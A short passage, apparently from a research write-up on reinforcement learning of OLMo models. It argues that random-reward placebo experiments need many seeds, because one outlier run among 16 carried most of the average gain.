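A random-reward placebo therefore needs many seeds. In the comparison of the two OLMo versions, one of the later version's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. A team that ran the placebo once or twice would probably have concluded that random rewards do nothing.
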